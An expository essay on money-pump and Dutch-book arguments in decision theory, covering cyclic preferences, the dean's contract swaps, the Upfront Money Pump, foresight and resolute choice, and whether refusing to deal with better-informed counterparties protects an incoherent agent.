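# Refusing to trade with better-informed counterparties as a defence against money pumps

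## What a money pump is and what the exploiter needs

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent (a person, firm or machine), that leaves the agent having paid for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists, who study how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and values, use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The best-known pattern is a circle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader who knows about the circle and has A, B and C available can keep offering the agent an item it prefers to the one it holds, charging for each trade, until the agent is back with the item it started with.

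An agent with this fault could fix its preferences, or it could keep them and screen its counterparties. A counterparty is the other side of a trade, and screening means deciding whether to deal with one based on evidence about who it is and why it is offering the trade. The agent screens to avoid exploiters, who design offers to profit from a fault in another agent's preferences or beliefs.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that self-improving AI systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, he gave exploitation as a reason. He argued that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, and that a system that can examine its own structure will want to remove all such weaknesses, if the drawbacks are not too great.

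### Preferences and the four axioms

In the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers A to B when it takes A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. The options may be sure things or gambles. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how preferences over gambles should hang together. It gives each possible outcome a number, the outcome's utility, and values a gamble by weighting each utility by its probability and adding up:

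expected utility = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are the outcomes, p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities, and u is the utility function. The agent prefers the gamble with the higher total. In the encyclopedia's holiday example, Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. Someone is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok has a utility of ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾.

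John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that nobody has to start from such numbers. If an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, works with four:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
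- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B after mixing both with the same chance of some third thing.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are coherent. People break the axioms in ways that look harmless, and *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an everyday example for most of them. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and is not indifferent between them, breaks Completeness. Someone who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, breaks Independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning cut by a third. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but would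 not accept even the smallest risk of sudden death to get the second, breaks Continuity.

Cyclic preferences violate Transitivity. No utility function u can represent them, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A). But they are easy to acquire. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar whenever the taste is the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, though, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

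In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz discusses people who save time by walking across a lawn. One more crossing never visibly changes the grass, so each seems worth the time it saves. After enough crossings the damage shows, and the walkers would rather have an uncrossed lawn. Rabinowicz attributes many such preference cycles to comparing options two at a time and in several respects at once.

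### The dean and the three contracts

Gustafsson's version of the standard money pump takes place in a university office in 1955. A dean has offered a new recruit a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). Two other contracts are available: an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The recruit prefers A to B, and B to C, because each time the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in pay. But the recruit prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference outweighs rank. The dean knows these preferences and offers to swap contracts for $20 per swap.

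| Swap | The recruit gives up | The recruit gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (full, $5,000) | C (assistant, $6,000) | $20 |
| 2 | C (assistant, $6,000) | B (associate, $5,500) | $40 |
| 3 | B (associate, $5,500) | A (full, $5,000) | $60 |

In each swap, the recruit gets a contract they prefer to the one they hand back. After the third swap, the recruit is back to the original contract and $60 poorer, and the dean is already offering contract C again.

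The dean could not do this to someone who valued the contracts at fixed sums of money, v(A), v(B) and v(C). That person would pay at most v(C) − v(A) for the first swap, v(B) − v(C) for the second and v(A) − v(B) for the third. These amounts add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and the dean gets no fee for at least one of the swaps.

The argument does not depend on the size of the fee or on charging it three times. In Gustafsson's general form, the first two swaps are free, and the exploiter sets the price of the last one low enough that the victim still prefers "A and slightly less money" to B. This assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up at least a little to get it. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump by never being willing to pay for anything.

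The money pump story predates the term, which Gustafsson traces to a 1965 work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) described a "cynical department head" who took $25 from a Mr. S. for each swap, and they credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. They also objected that Mr. S.'s preferences leave him no rational choice among the three jobs, because whichever one he picks, he prefers another.

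In all these versions the victim judges each offer as if it were the last. A victim who looks ahead can stop this pump, although other pumps work on people who look ahead.

### The Dutch book

Beliefs can have the same kind of fault. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It starts from a link between betting and credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in a proposition should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true, and should be willing to buy or sell at that price.

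Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads and a credence of 0.6 that it will land tails on the same toss. An exploiter sells the agent a bet on each outcome for 60 cents, and each bet pays $1 if it wins. Exactly one bet wins, so the agent loses 20 cents however the coin lands, and could have known this before the toss. Yet each bet was fair according to the agent's credences, because a 0.6 chance of gaining 40 cents and a 0.4 chance of losing 60 cents give an expected gain of zero.

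The agent can be exploited because the two credences add up to 1.2. By the axioms of probability, the credences in heads and in tails must add up to the credence in "heads or tails", which must be 1 because that outcome is certain (leaving aside a coin that lands on its edge). The agent can also be exploited if the credences add up to less than 1. If they were 0.4 and 0.4, the exploiter would buy both bets from the agent for 80 cents and collect the dollar.

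The general result, the Dutch Book theorem, is that if betting prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such set exists if the prices obey the axioms, at least when the number of bets is finite. Gustafsson counts Dutch-book arguments as money-pump arguments about credences. One practical difference for an exploiter is that the dean has to make the swaps in order, while a bookmaker can sell both bets in a single visit.

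### What the exploiter needs

An agent with faulty preferences or beliefs is money-pumped only if someone exploits those faults, and the exploiter needs five things.

| Need | How the dean meets it | Defence that attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the victim's preferences | "A little birdie" has reported them | Keep preferences private, and avoid traders who have learned them |
| The goods to offer | All three contracts are on the desk | Do not let one trader supply everything in the circle |
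| The chance to make further offers | The recruit is still in the office | Limit how often a trader may come back |
| A victim who keeps dealing | The recruit accepts any swap that looks good by itself | Look ahead, hold to a plan, or walk out |
| A profit above its costs | $60 a round for a short conversation | Make offers slow or expensive to put |

The exploiter's knowledge has to be fairly exact. If the dean offers B to a recruit who holds A, the recruit refuses, because the recruit prefers A to B. In betting, getting the direction wrong is worse, because the exploiter loses money. A bookmaker who bought the two bets on the coin when the agent's credences called for selling them would pay $1.20 to collect $1. The exploiter also has to know roughly how much each preference is worth to the victim, since the recruit might have refused a fee of $600 outright.

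The exploiter also needs to know how the agent chooses when offers come one after another. Knowing that the agent violates some axiom is not enough, because Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On Money Pumps*, showed that behaviour can satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

An exploiter who owns the goods risks a loss, because the victim may stop trading halfway. A recruit who takes contract C for $20 and then goes home has cost the university an extra $1,000 in salary. The dean in the story can ignore this because the dean keeps the $20 and the university pays the salary, but a trader who owned the goods would bear the loss. Gustafsson raises the same difficulty for one of the more elaborate pumps, in which the exploiter cannot be sure which item the victim will end up with and may have to give up something valuable to get the money.

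The exploiter must be able to make further offers because a single swap exploits nobody. If the recruit pays $20 for C and the dean makes no more offers, the recruit has bought a preferred contract at an acceptable price. A second swap leaves the recruit with B, which the recruit ranks below the original A, and the dean needs a third swap to sell A back. Repeated offers can even work against a wary victim, since the pump that Rabinowicz designed to beat foresight depends on an exploiter who keeps making offers.

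Gustafsson notes that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough for the philosophical argument, but an exploiter who wants a profit also has to cover expenses. Suppose it costs the dean $100 to find out the recruit's preferences and $10 in time to go once round the circle. Each round then clears $50, so the dean makes no profit until the third. The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests several possible reasons why actual cases are so hard to find, including that the gains per transaction are small, that the conditions are too specific for an exploiter to find and abuse, and that people recognise this sort of scheme and send the schemer away.

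Some defences change the agent itself. It can remove the fault by revising its preferences until they are no longer circular. It can use backward induction, predicting its last choice first and using that prediction to make the earlier ones. Or it can decide at the start to refuse every swap and keep to that decision even when a swap is tempting, a policy that decision theorists call resolute choice.

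Other defences, the subject of this report, leave the agent's preferences as they are and control which counterparties can learn about them, make an offer, or come back with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of Dutch books that an agent with incoherent credences might never face a clever bookmaker, "perhaps because she can take effective measures to avoid such folk", and that she can still decline to bet if she does face one. To avoid clever bookmakers, she has to be able to tell them from ordinary ones, and that depends first on what each bookmaker knows.

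## Three ways a trader can know more than you

A car dealer who knows that the gearbox is about to fail has knowledge of the goods, which is information about what the traded thing is worth. The dean in the story of the three contracts has knowledge of the trader, which is information about the other side's preferences, beliefs or rules for choosing. The dean also knows which offers are still to come, while the recruit sees one swap at a time.

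The dealer can overcharge even a buyer with coherent preferences, but the dean's scheme works only on someone with incoherent preferences. An agent that wants to avoid better-informed traders therefore has to decide which kinds of knowledge should make it refuse to trade.

### Two ways to lose on a coin

Someone tosses a coin, sees that it landed tails, and sells a bet that pays $1 if it landed heads. The buyer hasn't seen the coin and has a credence of 0.5 in each side, so it pays $0.50 for the bet and loses the money. Its credences add up to 1, as they should, and $0.50 was a fair price on its evidence. It lost only because it didn't know how the coin had landed.

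The agent with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails loses $0.20 to a bookmaker who knows only those two numbers. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, explains that the agent values the same thing at two prices, so the exploiter can sell it at the higher price and buy it back at the lower. Here that is a $1 bet on heads. Buying a $1 bet on tails for 60 cents has the same results as selling a $1 bet on heads for 40 cents, since either way the agent gains 40 cents on tails and loses 60 cents on heads. So the bookmaker has in effect sold the agent the heads bet for 60 cents and bought it back for 40.

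Nobody can do this to the buyer whose credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose a bookmaker sells that buyer h bets on heads and t bets on tails, where a negative number means that the bookmaker buys. The buyer pays 0.5(h + t) and collects h dollars on heads or t dollars on tails:

gain on heads = h − 0.5(h + t) = 0.5(h − t)

gain on tails = t − 0.5(h + t) = 0.5(t − h)

Each gain is the negative of the other, so no choice of h and t makes the buyer lose both ways. Even a bookmaker who knows all of this buyer's beliefs can only gamble without knowing how the coin landed. A bookmaker who has seen the coin needs to know little more about the buyer than that it will pay something for a bet on heads. Coherent credences therefore fully protect an agent from a Dutch book, but they give no protection against someone who has looked at the coin.

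### The rule against extra information

Philosophers who use these arguments to show that an agent is irrational restrict what the exploiter may know. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, say that the exploiter "must not possess any information that the agent lacks", because losing to someone with more information is not a sign of irrationality. The "cunning bettor" in Armendt's version knows the odds the agent has announced, but knows nothing about the world that the agent doesn't.

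Without such a rule, every uncertain belief would count as irrational. If an agent's credence in a proposition is strictly between 0 and 1, someone who knows the proposition is false can make a sure profit by selling the agent a bet on it, and someone who knows it is true can do so by buying one. Only an agent that was certain of the truth about everything would be safe.

Under the rule the exploiter may still know the agent's credences, because the agent knows them too. Christensen (1996) reports a common complaint that no clever bookmakers both know a person's degrees of belief and can compel that person to bet. In Armendt's scenario, though, the agent announces its odds and commits itself to bets of any size at those odds, so the bettor can turn a tiny fault into a large loss. Credences in heads and tails that add up to 1.01 cost the agent one cent on a pair of $1 bets, but $10,000 on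 a pair of $1 million bets.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's wording is a little too strict. A bookmaker who has seen the coin but sells both bets to every customer knows more than the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, yet the agent's 20-cent loss comes entirely from the agent's own prices. In his later book, Gustafsson requires only that the exploiter not rely on knowledge about what will happen that is unavailable to the agent, which handles this case correctly. He also mentions Briggs's suggestion that the test should be whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. That test gives the right answer here too. It also implies that the buyer who lost 50 cents was not shown to be irrational, provided the buyer had assumed that the seller would offer the same bet whichever way the coin landed.

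### An exploiter who knows the agent better than it knows itself

The rule against trading with better-informed counterparties is harder to apply when their extra information is about the agent. David Lewis ran into this problem in *Why conditionalize?* (1999), which he wrote as a course handout in 1972. He argues there that after learning E, a person's new credence in P should equal their old credence in "P and E" divided by their old credence in E.

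Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that tomorrow's forecast will be for rain, and a 0.4 chance that the forecast will be for rain and rain will follow. If it hears a forecast of rain, its credence in rain should become 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, but it underreacts to forecasts, so its credence would be only 0.6.

An exploiter can use Lewis's three-step plan against the agent. The exploiter first sells the agent two bets for 40 cents each. One pays $1 if rain is forecast and it rains, and the other pays 80 cents if rain is not forecast. The exploiter then waits for the forecast. If rain is forecast, the exploiter buys a bet from the agent that pays $1 if it rains, at the agent's new price of 60 cents.

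| Outcome | Agent pays for the first two bets | Agent collects on them | Agent receives for the third bet | Agent pays out on it | Agent's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast, rain | $0.80 | $1.00 | $0.60 | $1.00 | −$0.20 |
| Rain forecast, no rain | $0.80 | $0 | $0.60 | $0 | −$0.20 |
| No rain forecast | $0.80 | $0.80 | no trade | no trade | $0 |

The agent can lose but cannot gain. Armendt notes that a side bet can turn a conditional loss like this into a certain one. Here the exploiter would also sell the agent a bet that costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if the forecast is for rain. The agent would then lose 10 cents whatever happened.

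Both the exploiter and the agent have to hear the forecast. An exploiter who learned more detail than the agent did could also make money, but Lewis says this wouldn't show that the agent is irrational.

The plan requires the exploiter to know in advance that the agent will underreact. If the agent's credence were going to jump to 0.9, the exploiter would have to reverse every trade. Lewis credits this point to D. Kaplan, a student at Princeton, and to Gilbert Harman. He grants that if the agent does not know which way its own beliefs would move, the exploiter wins by knowing more, and the loss does not show that the agent is irrational. But he replies that being unable to tell how a given experience would change one's beliefs is a different kind of irrationality.

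Lewis was writing about what he called a "severely idealized, superhuman subject", and his reply is less convincing for ordinary people. A bookmaker who has taken a customer's bets for years may know that she underreacts to forecasts, even if she has never noticed. Keeping her beliefs private is not much help, because she does not know what there is to hide.

### The offers still to come

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz say the agent must also know the whole sequence of offers in advance. In the dean's scheme, whether the recruit accepts the first swap, from A to C, depends on how many offers the recruit expects.

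A recruit who thinks there is only one offer accepts it, and can be led to accept the next two if the dean calls each one the last. A recruit who expects two offers predicts that they would go on to swap C for B. They prefer A to B, so they refuse the first swap and keep A without paying a fee. A recruit who expects all three offers predicts that they would accept the last one, so swapping C for B would mean paying to end up back at A. They prefer to keep C, so they accept the first swap and refuse the second, ending up with C for a single fee. The dean collects the full $60 only if the recruit does not know about the later offers or does not think about them.

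Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed another pump that works with nothing hidden, the Upfront Money Pump. In the dean's office, the dean would describe three offers at the start and then make them in order. Accepting any of them would end the dealing.

1. Pay $20 and keep contract A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The recruit works backwards from the last offer. At the third offer they would take C, because they prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A for $20, and they prefer to keep A. They have paid for a contract they already had, although they knew everything about the offers that the dean knew. A recruit who ranked the contracts consistently would pay nothing, because they could get their favourite free by waiting for the right offer or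 by refusing all three.

The dean could raise the price by making a longer list. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that if differences of one cent don't change the recruit's preferences, a long enough list of this kind makes the recruit pay more than $1 million to keep A.

In Rabinowicz's earlier pump with repeated offers, an agent could conclude that it should accept the first swap only if it predicted that it would choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Critics doubted that a rational agent must trust itself that far. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading, so the agent needs to trust itself only in situations it could reach by choosing rationally.

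When we ask whether an agent's preferences are rational, we can fairly assume that it knows all its trades in advance, because otherwise it could blame the loss on its ignorance. The assumption is more doubtful when we predict how an advanced AI system will behave, because its counterparties may not reveal their next offer. A system with cyclic preferences might then lose money even to the dean's simple three-swap scheme, despite reasoning well about everything it knows. That would be some reason to expect advanced systems to end up with transitive preferences, but it would not show that their original preferences were irrational.

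### Telling the losses apart

Real exploiters do not have to follow the philosophers' rule, and they usually know something extra. Suppose a bookmaker has seen the coin land tails and knows that a customer has credences of 0.6 in both heads and tails. Selling both bets would earn 20 cents, so the bookmaker sells only the bet on heads and earns 60 cents. A coherent customer with a credence of 0.5 in heads would have lost 50 cents. In that sense, 50 cents of the loss comes from ignorance and 10 cents from the customer's inflated price.

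The customer would have trouble working this out. If it had bought both bets, its receipts would show that it had paid $1.20 for a guaranteed $1. But it has only one losing bet on a coin, which might be due to bad luck, a dishonest seller or a faulty price. An exploiter who knows the goods often has no reason to build a complete Dutch book, so the customer may never see the clearest evidence of incoherence.

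The same problem arises with preferences. Suppose the recruit pays $20 to swap A for C, then hears that the university is about to cut assistant professors' pay, and pays another $20 to get A back. The recruit has paid $40 to end up where they started. Someone who saw only the trades could mistake this for a preference cycle, but the recruit had learned something new about C. If the dean knew about the cut all along, the recruit lost money because the dean was better informed, and the recruit's preferences don't need repair.

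An agent that screens its counterparties therefore has to find out what they know about the agent itself, not just whether they know more about the goods. Avoiding everyone who knows more about the goods would not keep out the bookmaker who has never seen the coin and has only a list of the agent's credences. It would also mean avoiding mechanics, doctors and most shopkeepers. Coherent agents have just as much reason to be careful with traders who know more about the goods, an advantage that economists study in models of informed trading.

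Even that would not protect the recruit from the Upfront Money Pump, where the dean has no information that the recruit lacks. A recruit who stays to hear the offers pays $20 to keep A, which they could have kept for free by leaving before the first offer and not coming back.

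## Whether walking away answers the money-pump argument

The simplest defence against the dean is to stop dealing. Frederic Schick argued in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986) that a victim who sees what is coming may reject the next offer and so stop the pump. Schick wrote that the victim "need not act as if he wore blinders", a line Rabinowicz quotes.

In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty calls this the foresight response and points out that it assumes that an agent can keep what it has by refusing the first trade. The assumption holds in the standard pump, where any refusal ends the trading.

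Rabinowicz shows that foresight stops every pump of this kind, however long the cycle and however many rounds the exploiter plans. An agent that uses backward induction knows before the first trade what it will finally hold. If it trades, it must prefer that final holding to what it has now, so it cannot end up with its original item and less money. It will not complete even one round, because if the recruit were going to finish with B after five payments, they would already have held B after two and would rather have stopped there.

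The recruit who looks ahead still trades with the dean, swapping A for C on terms they like, and then stops. A recruit who refused to deal with anyone who knew their preferences would have missed that swap. Foresight is a more selective defence than refusing to trade, but some money pumps exploit it.

### An exploiter who comes back

In 1995 Rabinowicz argued that foresight defeats the money pump. Two years later he found one that works even against an agent with foresight, in which a persistent exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses.

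Suppose the dean will make exactly three offers. Each lets the recruit pay $20 to swap their current contract for the next one in the circle. The recruit will accept the third offer whatever it is, because they prefer the new contract and nothing comes after it. By the same kind of reasoning, they will accept the second. So if they refuse the first offer, they expect to make two swaps and finish with B, $40 poorer. If they accept it, they expect to make three swaps and finish with A, $60 poorer. They would pay $20 to have A instead of B, so they accept the first offer.

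A refusal only reduces the number of swaps by one. It leaves the recruit one place further back in the circle, with a contract they would pay to get rid of. Rabinowicz proves that this holds for any number of offers, as long as the fees stay too small to reverse a preference.

Brian Skyrms had made a similar point about bets in 1993. Other philosophers had assumed that a bookmaker would go home if the customer refused to bet today. In a passage Rabinowicz quotes, Skyrms answered, "Deciding not to bet ever is not an option."

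In the rain forecast bets, suppose the customer knows that she will underreact to tomorrow's forecast. If it is for rain, she will sell for 60 cents a bet that she now thinks would then be worth 80 cents. The bookmaker will make that offer tomorrow whatever she does today, and adds one cent in her favour to every bet. Refusing today's three bets would forfeit three cents without protecting her from tomorrow's bad sale. So she takes them, and loses 6 cents if the forecast is for rain and 7 cents if it is not. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, notes that she does not need backward induction to decide this. She only has to believe that her choices today will change neither tomorrow's offer nor her answer to it.

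A policy of walking away would break that second condition, as one of Dougherty's examples shows. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she already has. For a small fee, a seller offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry, her strawberry for chocolate and her chocolate for vanilla. Jones prefers to accept each swap whatever she does about the other two, and after all three she again has a pint of each flavour, but less money.

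But Dougherty grants that this reasoning fails if refusing the first swap would cause Jones to refuse the others. She would then be choosing between three swaps and none, and would choose none. He excludes this possibility by assuming that Jones bases each choice solely on her preferences and that her choices do not change them. An agent with a settled habit of refusing does not meet these assumptions.

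The seller need not mean any harm, either. Dougherty suggests imagining a kindly old man who wants people to get the ice cream they like and lets them name their own fee, as long as they pay something. Screening sellers for bad intentions would not rule him out.

### Why refusal fails in the Upfront Money Pump

In the Upfront Money Pump, the dean offers to let the recruit keep A for $20, then to swap A for B, then to swap A for C. A recruit who reasons backwards pays the $20 at once. The recruit is free to refuse all three offers, which would leave them with A and all their money. But by the third offer only A and C are left, and the recruit prefers C. They know this from the start, so they cannot refuse the first offer expecting to keep A.

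Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove that paying is the only rational choice by assuming the opposite. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. The recruit would then reach the second offer without having made a mistake, and would still trust their own judgement. If it were rational to refuse that offer too, they would expect to take C at the third. But they prefer B, which they could get by accepting the second offer, so refusing it cannot be rational and they would take B. Since they prefer A less $20 to B, it was not rational to refuse the first offer.

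The recruit might try a narrower rule than refusing everything. Under the rule Gustafsson calls self-regulation, an agent avoids, where it can, any option that may lead to a result it would never pick from all the results open to it. Nobody would pick "A less $20" from a list that included A. So the recruit refuses the first offer, takes the second and ends up with B, having paid nothing. Gustafsson replies that the proof above applies to this recruit as well. He also describes a pump in which the rule doesn't help.

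Suppose the recruit is about to draw one of the three contracts from a hat. For $10, the dean will let them keep whatever they draw and make no more offers. Otherwise, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer to swap it for the next contract in the circle for $20. The recruit knows they would accept that swap whichever contract they drew, which would give them an equal chance of each contract, less $20. Paying $10 now gives them the same chances for half the price, so they pay. They could have had those chances for free by refusing both offers. Self-regulation cannot prevent this, because both results they can expect to reach are ones they would never pick from the full list.

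### Refusing against one's own preference

To walk away from the Upfront Money Pump, the recruit has to turn down C at the third offer despite preferring it to A. Following a rule of never dealing with the dean therefore means acting against a preference the recruit has at that moment, so the rule is a form of resolute choice. A resolute agent considers all the results it could reach, settles on one worth choosing, and carries out every step of the plan that leads there. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book.

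This assumes that one of the results is worth choosing. Rabinowicz calls a preference cycle benign if the agent can justify a choice from the whole set of options, and vicious if it cannot. With a vicious cycle, the recruit cannot justify any plan to be resolute about, because keeping A looks worse than holding out for C, which looks worse than taking B, which looks worse than keeping A. Even with a benign cycle, the result worth choosing might be B or C, in which case the resolute recruit would trade with the dean. The recruit therefore needs some further reason to settle on A by refusing every trade.

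Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of how a resolute agent keeps to its plan and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

| How the recruit refuses C at the third offer | Gustafsson's reply |
|---|---|
| They refuse it while still preferring it, all things considered | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
| Adopting the plan changes their preferences, and they now prefer A | If they had to change their preferences to be safe, the old ones were at fault |
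| Adopting the plan makes them unable to accept | The original problem did not include the option of tying one's own hands |
| They have a separate, higher-level preference for being steadfast | That preference belongs with everything else they care about, in their overall preferences |
| Their overall preferences include keeping to the plan, or not being money-pumped | By the third offer, the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply |
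| They keep to the plan only when they do not prefer to depart from it | They do prefer to depart from it |

The fifth account comes closest to how people ordinarily refuse to deal with someone. Gustafsson objects that wanting to avoid being money-pumped gives the recruit no reason to refuse the third offer, a free swap of A for a contract they prefer. At the last step of the standard pump, the recruit can still avoid paying for A, but Gustafsson calls the lost chance to have it for free a sunk cost, a loss that no present choice can undo.

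The recruit might refuse to trade because they dislike the dean, which is different from disliking being pumped. Many people would turn down a bargain from a known thief, and it is hard to call them irrational. But if the recruit cares that much about who is offering the contract, "C from the dean" is not the same option as C, and they may have no preference cycle over what the dean can offer. Someone could then run the pump with a trader the recruit does not mind, such as the kindly ice-cream seller.

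Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resolute agents. He denies that adopting a plan is always an extra option missing from the original problem, because a resolute agent could still abandon the plan at any step. He thinks keeping to a plan takes self-control, which people have in different degrees and can improve by training. Self-control is good to have, but rationality does not require it. Agents should treat a plan as feasible only if they expect to carry it out. On this view, whether the recruit can rationally plan to refuse everything depends on how well they keep their resolutions.

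### Three principles behind the argument

Gustafsson's case against cyclic preferences relies on three principles that bear directly on walking away.

The recruit's ability to walk away is already part of the money-pump argument. The argument relies on the Principle of Unexploitability, under which it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. More exactly, the principle applies when an agent knows what decision problem it faces and one available plan amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers. If that plan leaves the agent with A, and the agent prefers A to A less some money, then it is irrational to follow a plan that leaves it with A less that money. If the dean had locked the door and demanded $20, we would blame the dean. The recruit's payment looks irrational because they could have refused every offer and kept A.

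The philosopher Isaac Levi disputed this in a 2002 reply to the pump with the persistent exploiter. According to Rabinowicz, Levi objected that an agent facing the first offer can accept or refuse it, but can only predict what it will do about the later ones. The agent therefore doesn't have the option of refusing all the offers at any single point, and it never chooses something worse than another option open to it at the time. Levi compared the fees to a tax on cyclic preferences, and held that having to pay a tax does not make anyone irrational.

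Gustafsson agrees that paying at the first offer is rational, given the recruit's preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, because their circular structure prevents the recruit from securing A.

Rabinowicz instead changes the example so that the agent could settle its answers to all the offers at once, but in fact considers each offer separately. The agent can then refuse everything, just as someone offered three bets at once can refuse all three. Rabinowicz concludes only that an agent that wants to decide one thing at a time had better not have cyclic preferences, which is a weaker conclusion than Gustafsson's. Even so, it gives most agents a practical reason to avoid cycles, since making every decision in advance is burdensome and inconvenient.

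The second principle, Decision-Tree Separability, is that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen. A recruit violates this principle by turning down C at the third offer because of a plan they made at the first.

A common objection is that Separability in effect deprives the agent of its memory. On this view, having preferences does not oblige an agent to judge each step separately. A sensible agent would consider all the possible endings, rule out those in which it pays and gets nothing in return, and stick to a path that leads to one of the others, even if that means taking a step it dislikes.

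The objection shows that Separability needs an argument, but the charge about memory goes too far. An agent that respects Separability can remember that the dean has fleeced three colleagues, and can use this to predict the next offer or to judge whether a contract is genuine. Separability only forbids the agent to refuse C because of past events that make no difference to what happens next. Most everyday refusals to deal with a swindler are compatible with this, since they concern what the swindler will do next, but refusing the last offer in the Upfront Money Pump violates Separability.

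Rabinowicz gives a different reason to doubt that a loss over time shows irrationality. Suppose a married couple own everything jointly, but each spouse trades alone. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. A trader can get the wife to pay to swap A for B, the husband to pay to swap B for C, and the wife to pay to swap C for A. The couple lose money although neither of them has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks that one person's choices at different times may be related in much the same way. The comparison is weaker for the recruit, whose preferences stay the same throughout, because the loss cannot be explained by a disagreement between earlier and later selves.

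The third principle, Preferential Invulnerability, makes the rarity of exploiters irrelevant. Under this principle, if certain preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation. Gustafsson's reason is that there is no "rational luck": whether the recruit is rational should not depend on whether they happen to meet the dean.

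David Lewis took a similar view of Dutch books. He remarked that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can refuse to do business with any who turn up (quoted in Levy 2014, *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*), but he thought neither fact answers the argument. Someone open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, and Lewis considered that irrational whether or not it is risky.

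Levy argues that the two facts are harder to dismiss for preferences. He targets Gustafsson's 2013 version of the argument, which has no exploiter. The agent has to choose one of the three contracts, and whichever it takes, it prefers another. Levy replies that preferences between pairs do not settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. In an example he borrows from John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would look cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome. Levy concludes that cyclic preferences seldom lead to an unsatisfying choice, and that an agent can avoid one when it might arise, for instance by picking at random.

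Maurice may not have cyclic preferences at all. Gustafsson would describe Maurice's options by what Maurice may reasonably care about, so that staying at home as a coward differs from staying at home without being one. Levy anticipates this kind of reply and says that some preferences must remain cyclic after such redescription, or the ban on cycles would rule nothing out. Levy's objection works against the 2013 argument. It seems not to affect the Upfront Money Pump, which appeared six years after his paper, because each offer is a choice between two things and the recruit never has to compare all three at once.

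Preferential Invulnerability also faces possible counterexamples, in which an exploitable agent seems perfectly rational. Rabinowicz describes someone with good reason to expect that brainwashing will leave them too sceptical about some claim. They are right to distrust their future opinion, yet a persistent bookmaker can make a sure profit from them. So a state of mind can be exploitable in some possible situation without being irrational. Cyclic preferences might have good grounds too, since they can come from comparing options in several respects. Rabinowicz admits that the cases differ in that the recruit does not expect their preferences to get worse.

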